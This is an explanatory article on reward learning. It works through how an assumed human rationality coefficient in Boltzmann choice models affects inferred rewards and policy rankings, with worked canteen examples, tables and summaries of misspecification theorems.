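# What happens to learned rewards and policies when the assumed level of human rationality is wrong

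## What is the rationality coefficient, and what does it mean to get it wrong?

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program infers what a person wants from what they choose. It produces a reward function, which gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person wants more. Programmers use it when they can't specify the goal themselves. Nobody has a formula for a polite reply or a considerate way to drive, but people can easily say which of two replies they prefer, and a car can record how they drive. Researchers call the inference from recorded behaviour inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), because ordinary reinforcement learning goes from a reward function to behaviour. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots, begins with the same kind of inference. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from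 the comparisons how to score an answer.

People don't always choose what they prefer. Ana buys lunch every day at a canteen that sells noodles and soup. She prefers noodles but sometimes buys soup because she is in a hurry or misreads the board. A program that treated every lunch as proof of her taste would infer on some days that she prefers noodles and on others that she prefers soup. Most methods therefore assume that people pick better options more often but don't always pick the best one. The rationality coefficient, written β, sets how much more often they pick the better options.

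### The choice rule

The usual assumption is the Boltzmann choice rule. If r(c) is the reward of option c, the probability that the person picks c is

P(c) ∝ exp(β r(c)),

where the sign ∝ means that one divides by the sum of the same expression over all the options, so that the probabilities add up to one. At β = 0 every option is equally likely. As β grows, the best option takes up more and more of the probability, and at infinity the person never errs. With two options the rule shrinks to P = σ(β × reward gap), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function. Statisticians know this two-option form as the Bradley–Terry model.

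Suppose noodles are worth 1 more to Ana than soup. Her lunches then depend on β like this:

| β | Chance that Ana picks noodles | Soup lunches in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 45 |
| 1 | 73% | 27 |
| 5 | 99.3% | fewer than 1 |

The gap affects Ana's choices as much as the coefficient does. If she liked noodles better by 5 and had β = 1, she would also pick them 99.3% of the time. Under this rule, mistakes are common when two options are nearly equal and rare when one is much better. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that a noisy chooser can be more informative than a flawless one, since the error rate depends on how strong the preference is. A flawless Ana would reveal only that she prefers noodles to soup. But to infer the strength of a preference from an error rate, the learner needs a value for β.

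The survey also derives the rule from a model of perception. Each option has a true value, but when choosing, the person perceives that value plus a random error and takes the option that looks best. If the errors follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the exponential rule follows exactly. The coefficient β multiplies the true values before the error is added, so a high β makes the errors small relative to the differences in value between options. Under this rule, adding a third option doesn't change the odds between the first two. If the canteen adds a salad, Ana will eat noodles and soup less often, but in the same ratio. The survey acknowledges that real people may well violate this.

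Many tasks take more than one choice. Suppose Ana is walking to lunch and reaches a corner where the left turn leads to a noodle stall and the right turn to a soup stall. Turning left earns her no reward in itself. For such tasks, the rule uses a Q-value in place of the reward: P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a)). Q(s, a) is the total reward expected from taking action a in situation s and carrying on from there. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) uses the reward form for one-off choices and the Q-value form for tasks with changing situations.

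Researchers differ over what "carrying on" means. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) uses optimal Q-values, which assume that Ana makes no more mistakes after the corner. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) uses "soft" Q-values, which assume that she stays just as noisy for the rest of the walk and add a bonus for randomness to the sum. So β = 1 may describe different behaviour in the two papers. Ghosal and colleagues apply the rule to demonstrations, such as Ana's walk, and to two other types of feedback (ways of giving evidence about reward). In a comparison, the person picks one of two whole routes. With a stop button, the options are all the moments at which the person could halt the machine.

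### Why β means nothing without a reward scale

The table above assumed a gap of 1 without specifying the reward scale. If we write Ana's same preference on a scale where the gap is 0.1, her coefficient has to be 10 to produce the same 73% of noodle lunches. Only the product of coefficient and gap enters the formula, so β has units of "per unit of reward", and its value depends on the scale just as a price per kilo differs from a price per gram. Calling someone "a β = 1 chooser" therefore means nothing until the reward scale is settled.

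Some papers, including *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022), leave out β because scaling the reward has the same effect as changing β, provided the choices are not deterministic. Knox and colleagues note an exception. If the training objective contains other terms that depend on the size of the rewards, rescaling the rewards affects those terms, while changing β does not. Because β and the reward scale are otherwise interchangeable, choices alone cannot identify β, according to the survey, and measuring it requires a reward function known in advance. Ghosal and colleagues get one by telling people which reward to pursue, then fit β to how well they pursue it.

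The effect of getting the rationality coefficient, β, wrong depends heavily on whether the learner can infer rewards of any size (a free scale) or only rewards of a set size (a fixed scale). *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed scale. It infers how much a user cares about each of several qualities of a text, with weights that must add up to one, and normalises each comparison so that the weighted gap between the texts never exceeds 1. Under those constraints, setting β = 1 would make the strong assumption that no choice could be more than 73% predictable, however firm the user's preference. The paper therefore infers β together with the weights.

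Some papers write the rationality coefficient as a temperature, the inverse of β, so a higher temperature means more random choices. Others call β itself the temperature, and still others write the coefficient as α.

### From choices to a reward, and from a reward to behaviour

Suppose the program has watched a hundred of Ana's lunches, 73 of them noodles. The likelihood of a candidate reward function is the probability it gives to the choices Ana made, and the maximum likelihood estimate is the candidate with the highest likelihood. For a learner that assumes β = 1, that candidate has a reward gap of almost exactly 1 in favour of noodles. Knox and colleagues describe maximum likelihood estimation as the common way to learn from comparisons, since minimising cross-entropy, the usual training loss, amounts to maximising the likelihood.

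A Bayesian learner assigns probabilities to several candidate reward functions. It starts with a prior, which is its set of probabilities before seeing the data. It multiplies each probability by the likelihood of the data under that reward function, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The rescaled probabilities are called the posterior. Suppose the program again assumes β = 1 and starts with two equally plausible candidates, one with noodles better by 1 and the other with soup better by 1. After one noodle lunch, the probability that noodles are better rises to 73%. After ten lunches, seven of them noodles, it is about 98%.

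The learned reward is then used to guide a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The policy ordering ranks all policies by their expected reward. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change this ordering. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) builds on this and other background results. It measures errors in an inferred reward with a distance that is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies the same way. Plain numerical distance would be misleading because a reward function and a hugely scaled-up copy of it are far apart numerically but rank all policies the same way.

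Regret is the true reward lost by optimising the inferred reward instead of the true one. Suppose Ana's true reward is 1 higher for noodles than for soup. If a program that orders her lunch infers that she prefers soup, it orders soup and the regret is 1 per order. If it infers that noodles are better by 3, it still orders noodles and the regret is zero.

### A wrong number and a wrong model

The true coefficient, β*, describes the person, and the assumed coefficient, β̂, is the one the learner uses. The learner overestimates the person's rationality when β̂ is above β* and underestimates it when β̂ is below β*. Suppose the noodle gap is again 1 and Ana is badly distracted, with β* = 0.2. A learner with β̂ = 1 overestimates her rationality. Given the true gap, it would expect her to eat soup at 27 lunches in a hundred, but she eats it at 45. If she is careful, with β* = 5, the same learner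 underestimates her rationality. It would still expect 27 soup lunches in a hundred, but she eats fewer than one. Comparing β̂ with β* is meaningful only if both refer to the same reward scale.

A wrong coefficient is one kind of misspecification. In the general definition Skalse and Abate use, a behavioural model is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, and a learner's model is misspecified whenever it differs from the function that produced the data. A learner with a wrong β̂ has picked the wrong function from a family that contains the true one. With other errors, the true function is outside the family, so no value of β can correct the model.

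Suppose Ana tends to take whatever the board lists first, and the board lists soup first. She now eats soup more often than noodles, though she still prefers noodles. The Boltzmann rule can't produce that pattern from her true reward at any β, since even at β = 0 it predicts she will choose noodles half the time. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that a fixed β treats every departure from a person's real preference as uniform random noise, whereas cognitive biases push judgements in a consistent direction. In their example, a classic from psychology, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. Most judge it more probable that she is a bank teller active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller, which can't be true.

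The assumed noise can also have the wrong shape. According to the survey, some RLHF work assumes a person who follows the Boltzmann rule 90% of the time and answers at random otherwise. That person picks the worse of two options at least 5% of the time, however large the gap between them, whereas under the pure Boltzmann rule the error rate approaches zero as the gap grows. The person may also not yet know what they like. If Ana is new to the canteen, she chooses by her guess about the noodles. The Boltzmann rule describes a failure to optimise and does not model learning, so *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* applies the rule to an estimated reward and separately assumes that the estimate approaches the truth.

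Finally, the learner may be wrong about which quantity people respond to. Knox and colleagues compare two clips of a car. In the first, it speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it. In the second, it escapes a crash with a scrape. A model that adds up the rewards within each clip predicts that people will prefer the first, because the scrape lowers the total reward and the coming crash lies outside the clip. Knox and colleagues suspect that most readers prefer the second. Raising or lowering β only changes how strongly the model predicts a preference for the first clip.

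### The values in use

Few researchers measure β before they use it. Ghosal and colleagues sort earlier work into papers that omit the coefficient, which amounts to setting it to 1, and papers that pick a fixed, often heuristic value for all types of feedback. They place the 2017 study by Christiano and colleagues that helped to launch RLHF in the first group, and Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 paper, which introduced Bayesian IRL, in the second.

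Work published since their complaint still omits the coefficient or sets it to 1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the training losses for the reward models of OpenAI's InstructGPT and Meta's Llama 2, and both apply a logistic function to a difference of rewards without β. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes the same form as the default objective for reward models in RLHF. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025) design a scheme in which a grid operator learns from comparisons what it costs households to shift their electricity use. They include a separate coefficient for each household, but assume that all of them are known and set them to 1 "without loss of generality".

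The rationality coefficient β is harder to avoid in Bayesian IRL. Bajgar and colleagues observe that most current methods require the designer to supply it. In their main experiments, they generated demonstrations from artificial experts with β = 2 in small grid mazes, 3 in a moon-landing game and 5 in a highway-driving simulator, and gave the learner the same value in each case. This is a sensible way to test an algorithm, but with human demonstrators there is no such value to copy.

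A default coefficient of 1 may be only a choice of units if the reward scale is free, since the learner can stretch or shrink the rewards to compensate. If the scale is fixed, the default is a factual assumption about the person, and there is little reason to expect it to be true. In either case, it is doubtful that a single value fits all people and all types of feedback, because that would mean that a tired annotator is as reliable as an expert, or that showing a robot a whole route is as easy as choosing between two.

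Published results appear to conflict on how much harm a wrong value does. In the theory of Skalse and Abate (2023), summarised in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, the Boltzmann model tolerates at least moderate misspecification, and a wrong β̂ is harmless and leaves the policy ordering intact. But Ghosal and colleagues report from their experiments that overestimating β can have "dire effects" on both the inferred reward and the regret.

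## When does a wrong coefficient leave the inferred ranking intact?

In the Boltzmann rule the coefficient and the reward appear only as a product, so a learner can make up for a wrong coefficient by inferring rewards of a different size. Let Δ be Ana's true reward gap between noodles and soup. She picks noodles with probability σ(β*Δ). A learner that assumes β̂ and has recorded plenty of her lunches settles on the gap that reproduces this probability, which is

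(β*/β̂) × Δ.

Take the hundred lunches again, 73 of them noodles. The natural logarithm of the odds, 73 to 27, is almost exactly 1, and the learner gets its gap by dividing that 1 by β̂:

| Assumed coefficient β̂ | Inferred gap | Noodle lunches predicted in 100 | Inferred favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 73 | noodles |
| 1 | 1 | 73 | noodles |
| 5 | 0.2 | 73 | noodles |

All three learners fit the data equally well and differ only in how strong a preference for noodles they infer. The learner with β̂ = 5 assumes Ana chooses carefully, so it attributes her 27 soup lunches to a weak preference for noodles. The learner with β̂ = 0.2 assumes she makes mistakes even when a lot is at stake, so it infers a strong preference. Because β̂ is positive, dividing by it can't turn a preference for noodles into one for soup.

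The same goes for longer menus. Suppose noodles, soup and salad are worth 2, 1 and 0 to Ana, and β* = 1. The log-odds between any two dishes equal the coefficient times their reward gap, so a learner with β̂ = 5 infers rewards of 0.4, 0.2 and 0. Every gap shrinks by a factor of five, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The learner might instead infer these rewards with the same constant added to each, but that affects neither the choices nor the ranking.

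### Why the argument carries over to sequences of choices

When Ana walks to lunch, the rule uses Q-values instead of rewards, so the argument needs Q-values to grow and shrink along with the reward. Optimal Q-values do. They satisfy the Bellman equation,

Q*(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ × max Q*(s′, a′) ],

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. If we multiply every reward by 3, then Q-values three times as large solve the new equation, because the largest of several tripled numbers is three times the largest of the originals. The equation has only one solution, so those are the new Q-values. Tripling the reward therefore has the same effect on Ana's behaviour as tripling β.

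The "soft" Q-values, which include a bonus for randomness, come from a different behavioural model, maximal causal entropy, in which a weight α sets the size of the bonus. The choice rule is P(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)/α), so 1/α plays the role of β. Tripling the reward triples the soft Q-values only if α is tripled too, because the bonus has to scale with the reward. Behaviour then stays the same, so a learner with the wrong α can compensate by rescaling the reward.

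In sequential tasks, however, behaviour never fully determines the reward function, even when the learner has the right coefficient. If γ = 0.9, for example, we could give Ana an extra 0.9 reward for arriving at the noodle stall and subtract 1 from her reward in the next step. From the corner, the two changes cancel after discounting. Once she is at the stall, every option has lost the same amount, so she behaves as before. Researchers call this potential shaping. We could also move reward between the possible outcomes of a single action without changing the action's average reward. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) call this S′-redistribution. They prove that two reward functions rank all policies the same way exactly when some combination of potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number turns one into the other.

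A Boltzmann policy with a known β determines the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. This amounts to determining the policy ordering and the reward's scale, and a wrong β̂ corrupts only the scale.

### The formal result

To turn this into a theorem, one has to say what it means for a learner to cope with a wrong model. Let f be the behavioural model that the learner assumes and g the one that produced the data. The learner observes the policy g(R*), where R* is the true reward, and returns some reward function that would produce the same policy under f. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call f robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

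- If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are equivalent. Whatever the learner returns is therefore as good as the truth.
- Im(g) ⊆ Im(f), where Im stands for the set of policies that a model can produce. The learner never meets behaviour that its model rules out.
- If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are equivalent. The learner gets the right answer when its model is correct.
- f ≠ g. Otherwise there is no misspecification to be robust to.

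The requirement that f work when it is correct matters even though f is incorrect here. It excludes cases where f maps two very different reward functions to the same policy, but g happens never to produce that policy.

Calling two reward functions "equivalent" can mean that they order policies the same way, or only that they have the same optimal policies. Both definitions are all or nothing, so Skalse and Abate also use a graded version, in which the learned reward must lie within some distance ε of the true one. To compute this distance, called STARC, they use potential shaping and S′-redistribution to make each reward function as short as possible as a vector, then divide it by its length. The STARC distance is half the ordinary distance between the two resulting vectors. It runs from 0, for the same policy ordering, to 1, for the opposite ordering, and a small distance guarantees a small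 worst-case regret.

If Ana faces the same canteen menu every day, standardising the rewards amounts to subtracting their average and dividing by the length of the resulting vector. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for noodles, soup and salad become 0.71, 0 and −0.71. The shrunken rewards 0.4, 0.2 and 0 become the same three numbers, so the distance is 0. A learner that swapped soup and salad would be at distance 0.5, and one that reversed the whole ranking would be at distance 1.

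Skalse and Abate (2023) prove that the Boltzmann model is robust to any misspecification of β and to no other misspecification, where robust means that the inferred reward preserves the whole ordering of policies. The same holds for the maximal causal entropy model and α. The assumed coefficient must be positive and finite but need not be close to the true one, and the error in the inferred reward is zero when measured with a STARC metric.

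The "any" half of the theorem follows from the scale argument. If a policy is Boltzmann-rational for R with coefficient β*, it is also Boltzmann-rational for (β*/β̂) × R with coefficient β̂, so the learner can always find a reward that explains what it observes, and every such reward ranks policies correctly. The "nothing else" half depends on a lemma. For a model f like this one, a learner that assumes f is sure to infer the right ranking only if the true model amounts to changing the reward in some order-preserving way and then applying f. Potential shaping and S′-redistribution don't affect the Boltzmann policy, so the only change left is scaling the reward, which is the same as changing β.

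Skalse and Abate give a reason to think this is not just a quirk of the exponential formula. Suppose a behavioural model is continuous, meaning that tiny changes in reward cause only tiny changes in behaviour, and that scaling a reward function up or down never changes the behaviour it predicts. Shrinking any reward function towards zero then leaves the behaviour unchanged, so by continuity the behaviour must match that for zero reward. Every reward function therefore produces the same behaviour, which makes the model useless. A useful continuous model must depend on scale for at least some reward functions, so the effect of a wrong coefficient may be absorbed into the scale of the inferred reward.

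### Coefficients that vary

The theorem allows the true coefficient to depend on the reward function in any way. For example, people who love noodles might choose with β* = 5 and people who love soup with β* = 0.2. A learner that assumes β̂ = 1 and studies each person separately will still infer each person's ranking of the dishes correctly, because the wrong coefficient multiplies all of a person's inferred rewards by the same factor. But it will misjudge how strongly a noodle lover feels compared with a soup lover.

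A coefficient that changes with the situation is another matter. Suppose half of Ana's lunch breaks are rushed. On those days the canteen serves noodles and soup, noodles are worth 2 more to her, and she chooses with a coefficient of 0.2. On the calm days it serves curry and salad, curry is worth 1 more, and her coefficient is 5. A learner with β̂ = 1 compares these gaps:

| | True gap | Ana's coefficient | Inferred gap |
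|---|---|---|---|
| Rushed days: noodles over soup | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Calm days: curry over salad | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The learner gets both favourites right, so the best policy under the inferred reward is also the best policy for Ana, but the rest of the ordering is wrong. If the canteen could afford only one of the two better dishes, Ana would want it to keep the noodles, but the inferred reward favours the curry by a wide margin.

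This pattern is general. An action's gap is the difference between its Q-value and that of the best action in the same situation. A learner that assumes a constant coefficient β̂ multiplies every gap in a situation by that situation's true coefficient divided by β̂. The best actions have a gap of zero, so they remain best. But an imperfect policy's total shortfall is the discounted sum of its gaps, so if some situations now count 25 times as much as others, the ranking of two imperfect policies can easily reverse.

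It also follows from a theorem about the weaker sense of equivalence, in which only the optimal policies have to match. Skalse and Abate show that a learner that assumes the Boltzmann model recovers the optimal policies if and only if the person takes every action with some positive probability and takes the optimal actions most often. A person whose coefficient varies between situations meets this condition as long as the coefficient stays positive. So does the person who follows the Boltzmann rule 90% of the time and answers at random otherwise. Ana, who takes whatever the board lists first, doesn't meet it if this habit leads her to eat soup more often than noodles.

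People who follow the maximal causal entropy model don't always fit the Boltzmann model. For example, a traveler might choose between a direct train and a slightly faster route with several changes. The faster route is optimal for someone who never misses a connection, but a person who expects to make mistakes later may take the direct train more often. A learner that uses the Boltzmann model could then conclude that this person likes the direct train for its own sake. The learner's assumed Q-values can therefore matter more than its assumed coefficient.

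The guarantee for varying coefficients also needs a reward function that can assign different values in different situations. If the canteen served noodles and soup every day and the learner had to give each dish the same value on rushed and calm days, no single gap between the two values would reproduce both patterns of choice.

### Errors that the learner can't absorb

The tolerance for a wrong β is more remarkable because errors in the model's other parameters, such as the discount factor, can change the ranking. Suppose Ana can go straight to the canteen for lunch or stop at a bakery first. For any number x, we add 0.9x to the reward for entering the bakery and subtract x from the reward for leaving it. If Ana's discount factor is 0.9, this is potential shaping and her behaviour doesn't change. At a discount factor of 0.89, the detour gains 0.01x. With x = 1,000, the gain is 10, which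 is enough to determine which route she prefers if her other rewards are around 1.

So two reward functions can produce identical behaviour from Ana but differ on the bakery when the learner evaluates them at 0.89. The learner returns the same answer in both cases, so it must be badly wrong in at least one. In 2024 Skalse and Abate proved that a nearly correct discount factor γ need not give a nearly correct ranking, though they had presumed in 2023 that it would. However small the error in γ, no bound below 0.5 on the STARC distance holds for all reward functions, and a reward function that values all policies equally is also at a distance of 0.5 from the truth.

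The paper proves the same about the transition dynamics, the learner's model of where actions lead. Its example is a grid with a slippery floor, where someone who tries to step right moves right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for any of these moves, while another gives −1 for the straight step and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 on the slippery floor, so a learner that has watched someone there can't tell them apart. On a dry floor only the straight step happens, and the first function gives it 1 while the second gives it −1. Even a learner with a perfect behavioural model can therefore infer a reward that is wrong when used on a dry floor, so every guarantee about β holds only for the environment in which the learner observed the person.

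These are worst-case results. The bakery example needs bonuses and penalties a thousand times larger than anything else Ana cares about, and a learner biased towards modest rewards might never infer them. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the permitted reward functions can remove such counterexamples. For instance, if only a single transition carries any reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal. Still, an error in β multiplies all gaps by the same number, whereas an error in γ or in the dynamics changes some gaps relative to others, which rescaling can't undo.

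Discounting may prevent a learner from identifying the optimal policy even when the learner models the discounting correctly. Behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, giving a reward at time t the weight 1/(1 + kt), where k sets how quickly the weight falls. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a person deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising in the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit in the step after that is 30. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the outset, so the person joins. Once they have joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so they go home. The paper extends Boltzmann rationality to such people and shows that inverse reinforcement learning generally can't identify the correct optimal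 policy from their behaviour, even if the rationality coefficient β is known exactly.

A learner that assumes people never err is in effect using β̂ = ∞, and Skalse and Abate show that this optimality model is not robust to any misspecification. Outside trivially small problems, it can't recover the policy ordering even from a flawless person, since a flawless Ana reveals her favourite dish and nothing about the others. It can recover the optimal policies, but is guaranteed to do so only if the model is exactly right. The learner's only evidence is the set of actions the person takes, and each set corresponds to a different answer, so any departure from the model leads to a wrong answer in some case. A learner with β̂ = 50 could still explain 27 soup lunches by a tiny preference for noodles, whereas one with β̂ = ∞ would have to conclude that Ana likes both dishes equally.

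### When the learner can't rescale

Everything so far assumes that the reward weights can take any overall scale, so it does not cover learners whose weights must add up to one or form a vector of length one.

Suppose Ana's gap between noodles and soup can't exceed 1 in either direction, the limit that Shen and colleagues impose on their comparisons, and the learner assumes β̂ = 1. If her gap is 1 and β* = 5, she eats noodles at 99.3% of lunches, but no permitted reward function predicts more than 73%. Im(g) is then no longer inside Im(f), so the theorem doesn't cover what the learner will infer. A maximum likelihood learner would infer a gap of 1, the largest allowed, so with two dishes it would still identify the right favourite. But when several weights have to share a fixed total, a wrong coefficient can change the ranking.

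The type of restriction matters too. A cap on the size of rewards lets the learner shrink them but limits how far it can stretch them. A learner that overestimates β compensates by shrinking the rewards, so with ample data the guarantee still holds. One that underestimates β has to stretch them and may hit the cap. A rule that fixes the size exactly prevents both adjustments. The exception that Knox and colleagues noted, for training objectives with other terms that depend on the size of the rewards, is milder because the learner can still rescale, though the objective penalizes it for doing so.

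The literature is inconsistent on whether robustness carries over to restricted sets of reward functions. According to Theorem 4.1 of the 2023 paper, if f is robust to g on the set of all reward functions, it is also robust on any restricted set where f and g still differ. Theorem 82 of the long 2024 paper repeats this. The theorem can't be right as stated, because the definition of robustness on a restricted set requires that permitted reward functions be able to explain the data, and with a fixed scale they often can't, as Ana's 99.3% shows. In the shorter 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate include the missing condition, which is that the order-preserving change to the reward must never lead out of the permitted set. Rescaling leads out of any set of rewards with a fixed scale, so the theorem that a wrong β is harmless doesn't apply to learners that normalise their rewards.

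### When the observed behaviour is slightly off

The theorem about β also assumes that the learner knows the person's policy exactly. A real learner approximates the policy from a finite number of observed choices. Ideally, a small error in the policy would cause only a small error in the inferred reward.

Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous behavioural model has this guarantee. They call a model g a δ-perturbation of f if, for every reward function, the two produce policies no more than δ apart. A model can withstand all such perturbations exactly when reward functions that are far apart always lead to policies more than δ apart. Continuous models fail this test because opposite reward functions that are both close to zero produce almost the same policy. Suppose β̂ = 1. If noodles are better by 0.01, Ana picks them 50.25% of the time. If soup is better by 0.01, she picks noodles 49.75%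 of the time. These preferences are opposites, at STARC distance 1, but her choice probabilities differ by only half a percentage point. Shrinking the 0.01 brings the two policies within any positive δ of each other.

This doesn't contradict the result about β, because the inferred ranking depends on which lunch Ana chooses more often, not on how much her behaviour changes. Raising β* from 0.2 to 5 increases her noodle lunches from 55% to 99.3% and leaves the ranking intact, while a drop from 50.25% to 49.75% reverses it.

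Fixing the overall length of reward functions doesn't exclude nearly indifferent ones, because a large reward function can still give noodles 10.01 and soup 10. Excluding such near-ties would require fixing the size of the differences between options, after removing everything that has no effect on the policy ordering. But that would also take away the freedom to rescale that makes a wrong β harmless.

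Skalse and Abate don't find the near-zero examples too worrying in themselves, since few people are likely to have such reward functions. This is less reassuring when β* is low, because the learner infers (β*/β̂) times the true reward and so can't distinguish a distracted person with ordinary preferences from a careful person who hardly cares. For small gaps, Ana's share of noodle lunches differs from 50% by about a quarter of β*Δ. Anything that shifts her recorded choices by more than this difference in the wrong direction reverses the inferred preference. With a gap of 1, that takes a shift of 49 percentage points when β* = 5, 5 points when β* = 0.2, and half a point when β* = 0.02.

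Chance alone can cause shifts of that size. Suppose the gap is 1 and the learner has recorded a hundred lunches. The probability that soup lunches outnumber noodle lunches is less than one in a million if β* = 1, but about 14% if β* = 0.2. If the true gap is 0.01 and β* = 1, the learner needs roughly 160,000 lunches before Ana's preference is detectable at two standard errors. The assumed coefficient affects none of these figures. With a free scale and no prior, the maximum likelihood favourite is whichever dish Ana ate more often, whatever the value of β̂.

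## When does a wrong coefficient change which outcomes are ranked higher?

A learner that can infer rewards of any size compensates for a wrong coefficient by scaling the rewards up or down. Many learners can't do this because their designers fix the reward scale in advance. Hsu and Mazumdar (2023), in *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression*, study a model that fixes the scale by requiring the weight vector to have length one, and a separate coefficient sets the noise. Shen and colleagues fix the scale by requiring the weights to add up to one.

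Bayesian learners often restrict the scale for convenience, because they can compute the posterior exactly if the list of candidate rewards is finite. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) allowed each of three reward parameters four values, which makes 64 candidates. Ghosal and colleagues divided their reward space into 1,000 points. Such a list may contain rewards of several sizes, but it may not include the rescaled copy of the true reward that would compensate for a wrong β̂.

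The learner then has to choose another reward, usually one whose weights have a different direction, meaning different ratios between them. These ratios determine how much of one attribute makes up for the loss of another, so when they change, some outcomes change places in the ranking.

### An example with two attributes

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the canteen scores every dish for taste and for speed of service, and Ana's reward is 0.866 × taste + 0.5 × speed. These weights form a vector of length one at 30° to the taste axis. Her coefficient is β* = 1. She chooses between two dishes at a time. In half of the pairs, the dishes differ only by one point of taste, and in the other half only by one point of speed. She picks the tastier dish 70.4% of the time, which is σ(0.866), and the faster one 62.2% of the time, which is σ(0.5).

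The learner knows that the weights have length one, so it only has to find an angle t, with weights cos t and sin t. Write p₁ for 0.704 and p₂ for 0.622. With unlimited data, the maximum likelihood estimate is the angle that maximises

p₁ ln σ(β̂ cos t) + (1 − p₁) ln σ(−β̂ cos t) + p₂ ln σ(β̂ sin t) + (1 − p₂) ln σ(−β̂ sin t).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

tan t = (p₂ − σ(β̂ sin t)) / (p₁ − σ(β̂ cos t)).

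If β̂ = 1, the top and bottom of the fraction are both zero at 30°, because the learner predicts both percentages exactly. For other values of β̂ we have to solve the equation numerically:

| Assumed coefficient β̂ | Inferred angle | Taste weight | Speed weight | Points of speed worth one point of taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 31° | 0.86 | 0.51 | 1.67 |
| 1 (correct) | 30° | 0.87 | 0.50 | 1.73 |
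| 2 | 24° | 0.91 | 0.41 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 7.7° | 0.99 | 0.13 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 3.3° | 1.00 | 0.06 | 17 |

At β̂ = 5, the learner values one point of taste at 0.99 and three points of speed at 0.40, so it prefers the taste. Ana values them at 0.87 and 1.5, so she has the opposite preference. Even β̂ = 2 reverses some choices. Ana would give up one point of taste for two points of speed, but a learner with β̂ = 2 wouldn't.

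With the true weights and β̂ = 5, a learner would predict that Ana picks the tastier dish 98.7% of the time and the faster one 92.4% of the time. Her choices are much noisier than that. If the scale were free, the learner would fit them by shrinking the weights to 0.17 and 0.10. With the length fixed, it can lower one weight only by raising the other, so the angle changes. Near the taste axis, a large cut in the speed weight requires only a small increase in the taste weight. Turning from 30° to 7.7° cuts the speed weight from 0.50 to 0.13 and raises the taste weight only from 0.87 to 0.99. The learner now predicts 66% for the speed comparisons, close to the true 62%, while its already bad predictions about taste get only slightly worse.

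At β̂ = 5 the likelihood has a second, lower peak at about 72°, where speed gets most of the weight. A program that climbs the likelihood step by step from a bad starting point could stop there and return an estimate in which Ana cares mainly about speed.

A learner that underestimates β has the opposite problem, which hardly shows in the table because Ana is so noisy. Suppose she is careful instead, with β* = 5, and the learner assumes 1. She picks the tastier dish 98.7% of the time and the faster one 92.4% of the time. To match these choices, the learner would need to make both weights five times larger. Since it can't, it raises the smaller weight at the expense of the larger one and ends up at about 41°. It then ranks 1.5 points of speed above one point of taste, though Ana prefers the taste.

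If Ana never errs, both percentages are 100 and the estimate is 45° for every positive, finite β̂. This conflicts with a proposition by Ghosal and colleagues that the true reward is a maximum likelihood estimate at any β̂ when the person is optimal. They argue that because the chosen option is the best one under the true reward, no other reward makes that choice more probable. This doesn't follow, because at β̂ = 1, for instance, weights at 45° make Ana's choices more probable than her true weights do. The proposition does hold in the limit of infinite β̂, where every angle between 0° and 90° gives her choices a probability of 1.

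Restricting the learner to a grid of candidate weights can distort the ranking whether β̂ is too high or too low. Suppose that each weight can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, that the true weights are 2 for taste and 1 for speed, and that β* = 1. With β̂ = 5, the best-fitting weights without the grid would be 0.4 and 0.2. The best fit on the grid is 1 and 0, so speed no longer affects the ranking. With β̂ = 0.2, the best-fitting weights without the grid would be 10 and 5. The best fit on the grid is 3 and 3, so taste and speed count equally.

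### Very large assumed coefficients

As β̂ grows, the maximum likelihood estimate approaches the solution of a simpler problem. Under the Boltzmann rule, the log-probability of choosing c is

ln P(c) = β̂ r(c) − ln Σ exp(β̂ r(c′)),

where the sum runs over the n options on the menu. The logarithm of that sum is at least β̂ times the highest reward on the menu, and exceeds it by at most ln n. Dividing by β̂ therefore gives

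ln P(c) / β̂ ≈ r(c) − (highest reward on the menu),

with an error of at most (ln n)/β̂. The right-hand side is zero if the person chose the best option and negative otherwise. Maximising the likelihood thus comes down to minimising the total shortfall, the reward that the person appears to have missed by choosing as they did.

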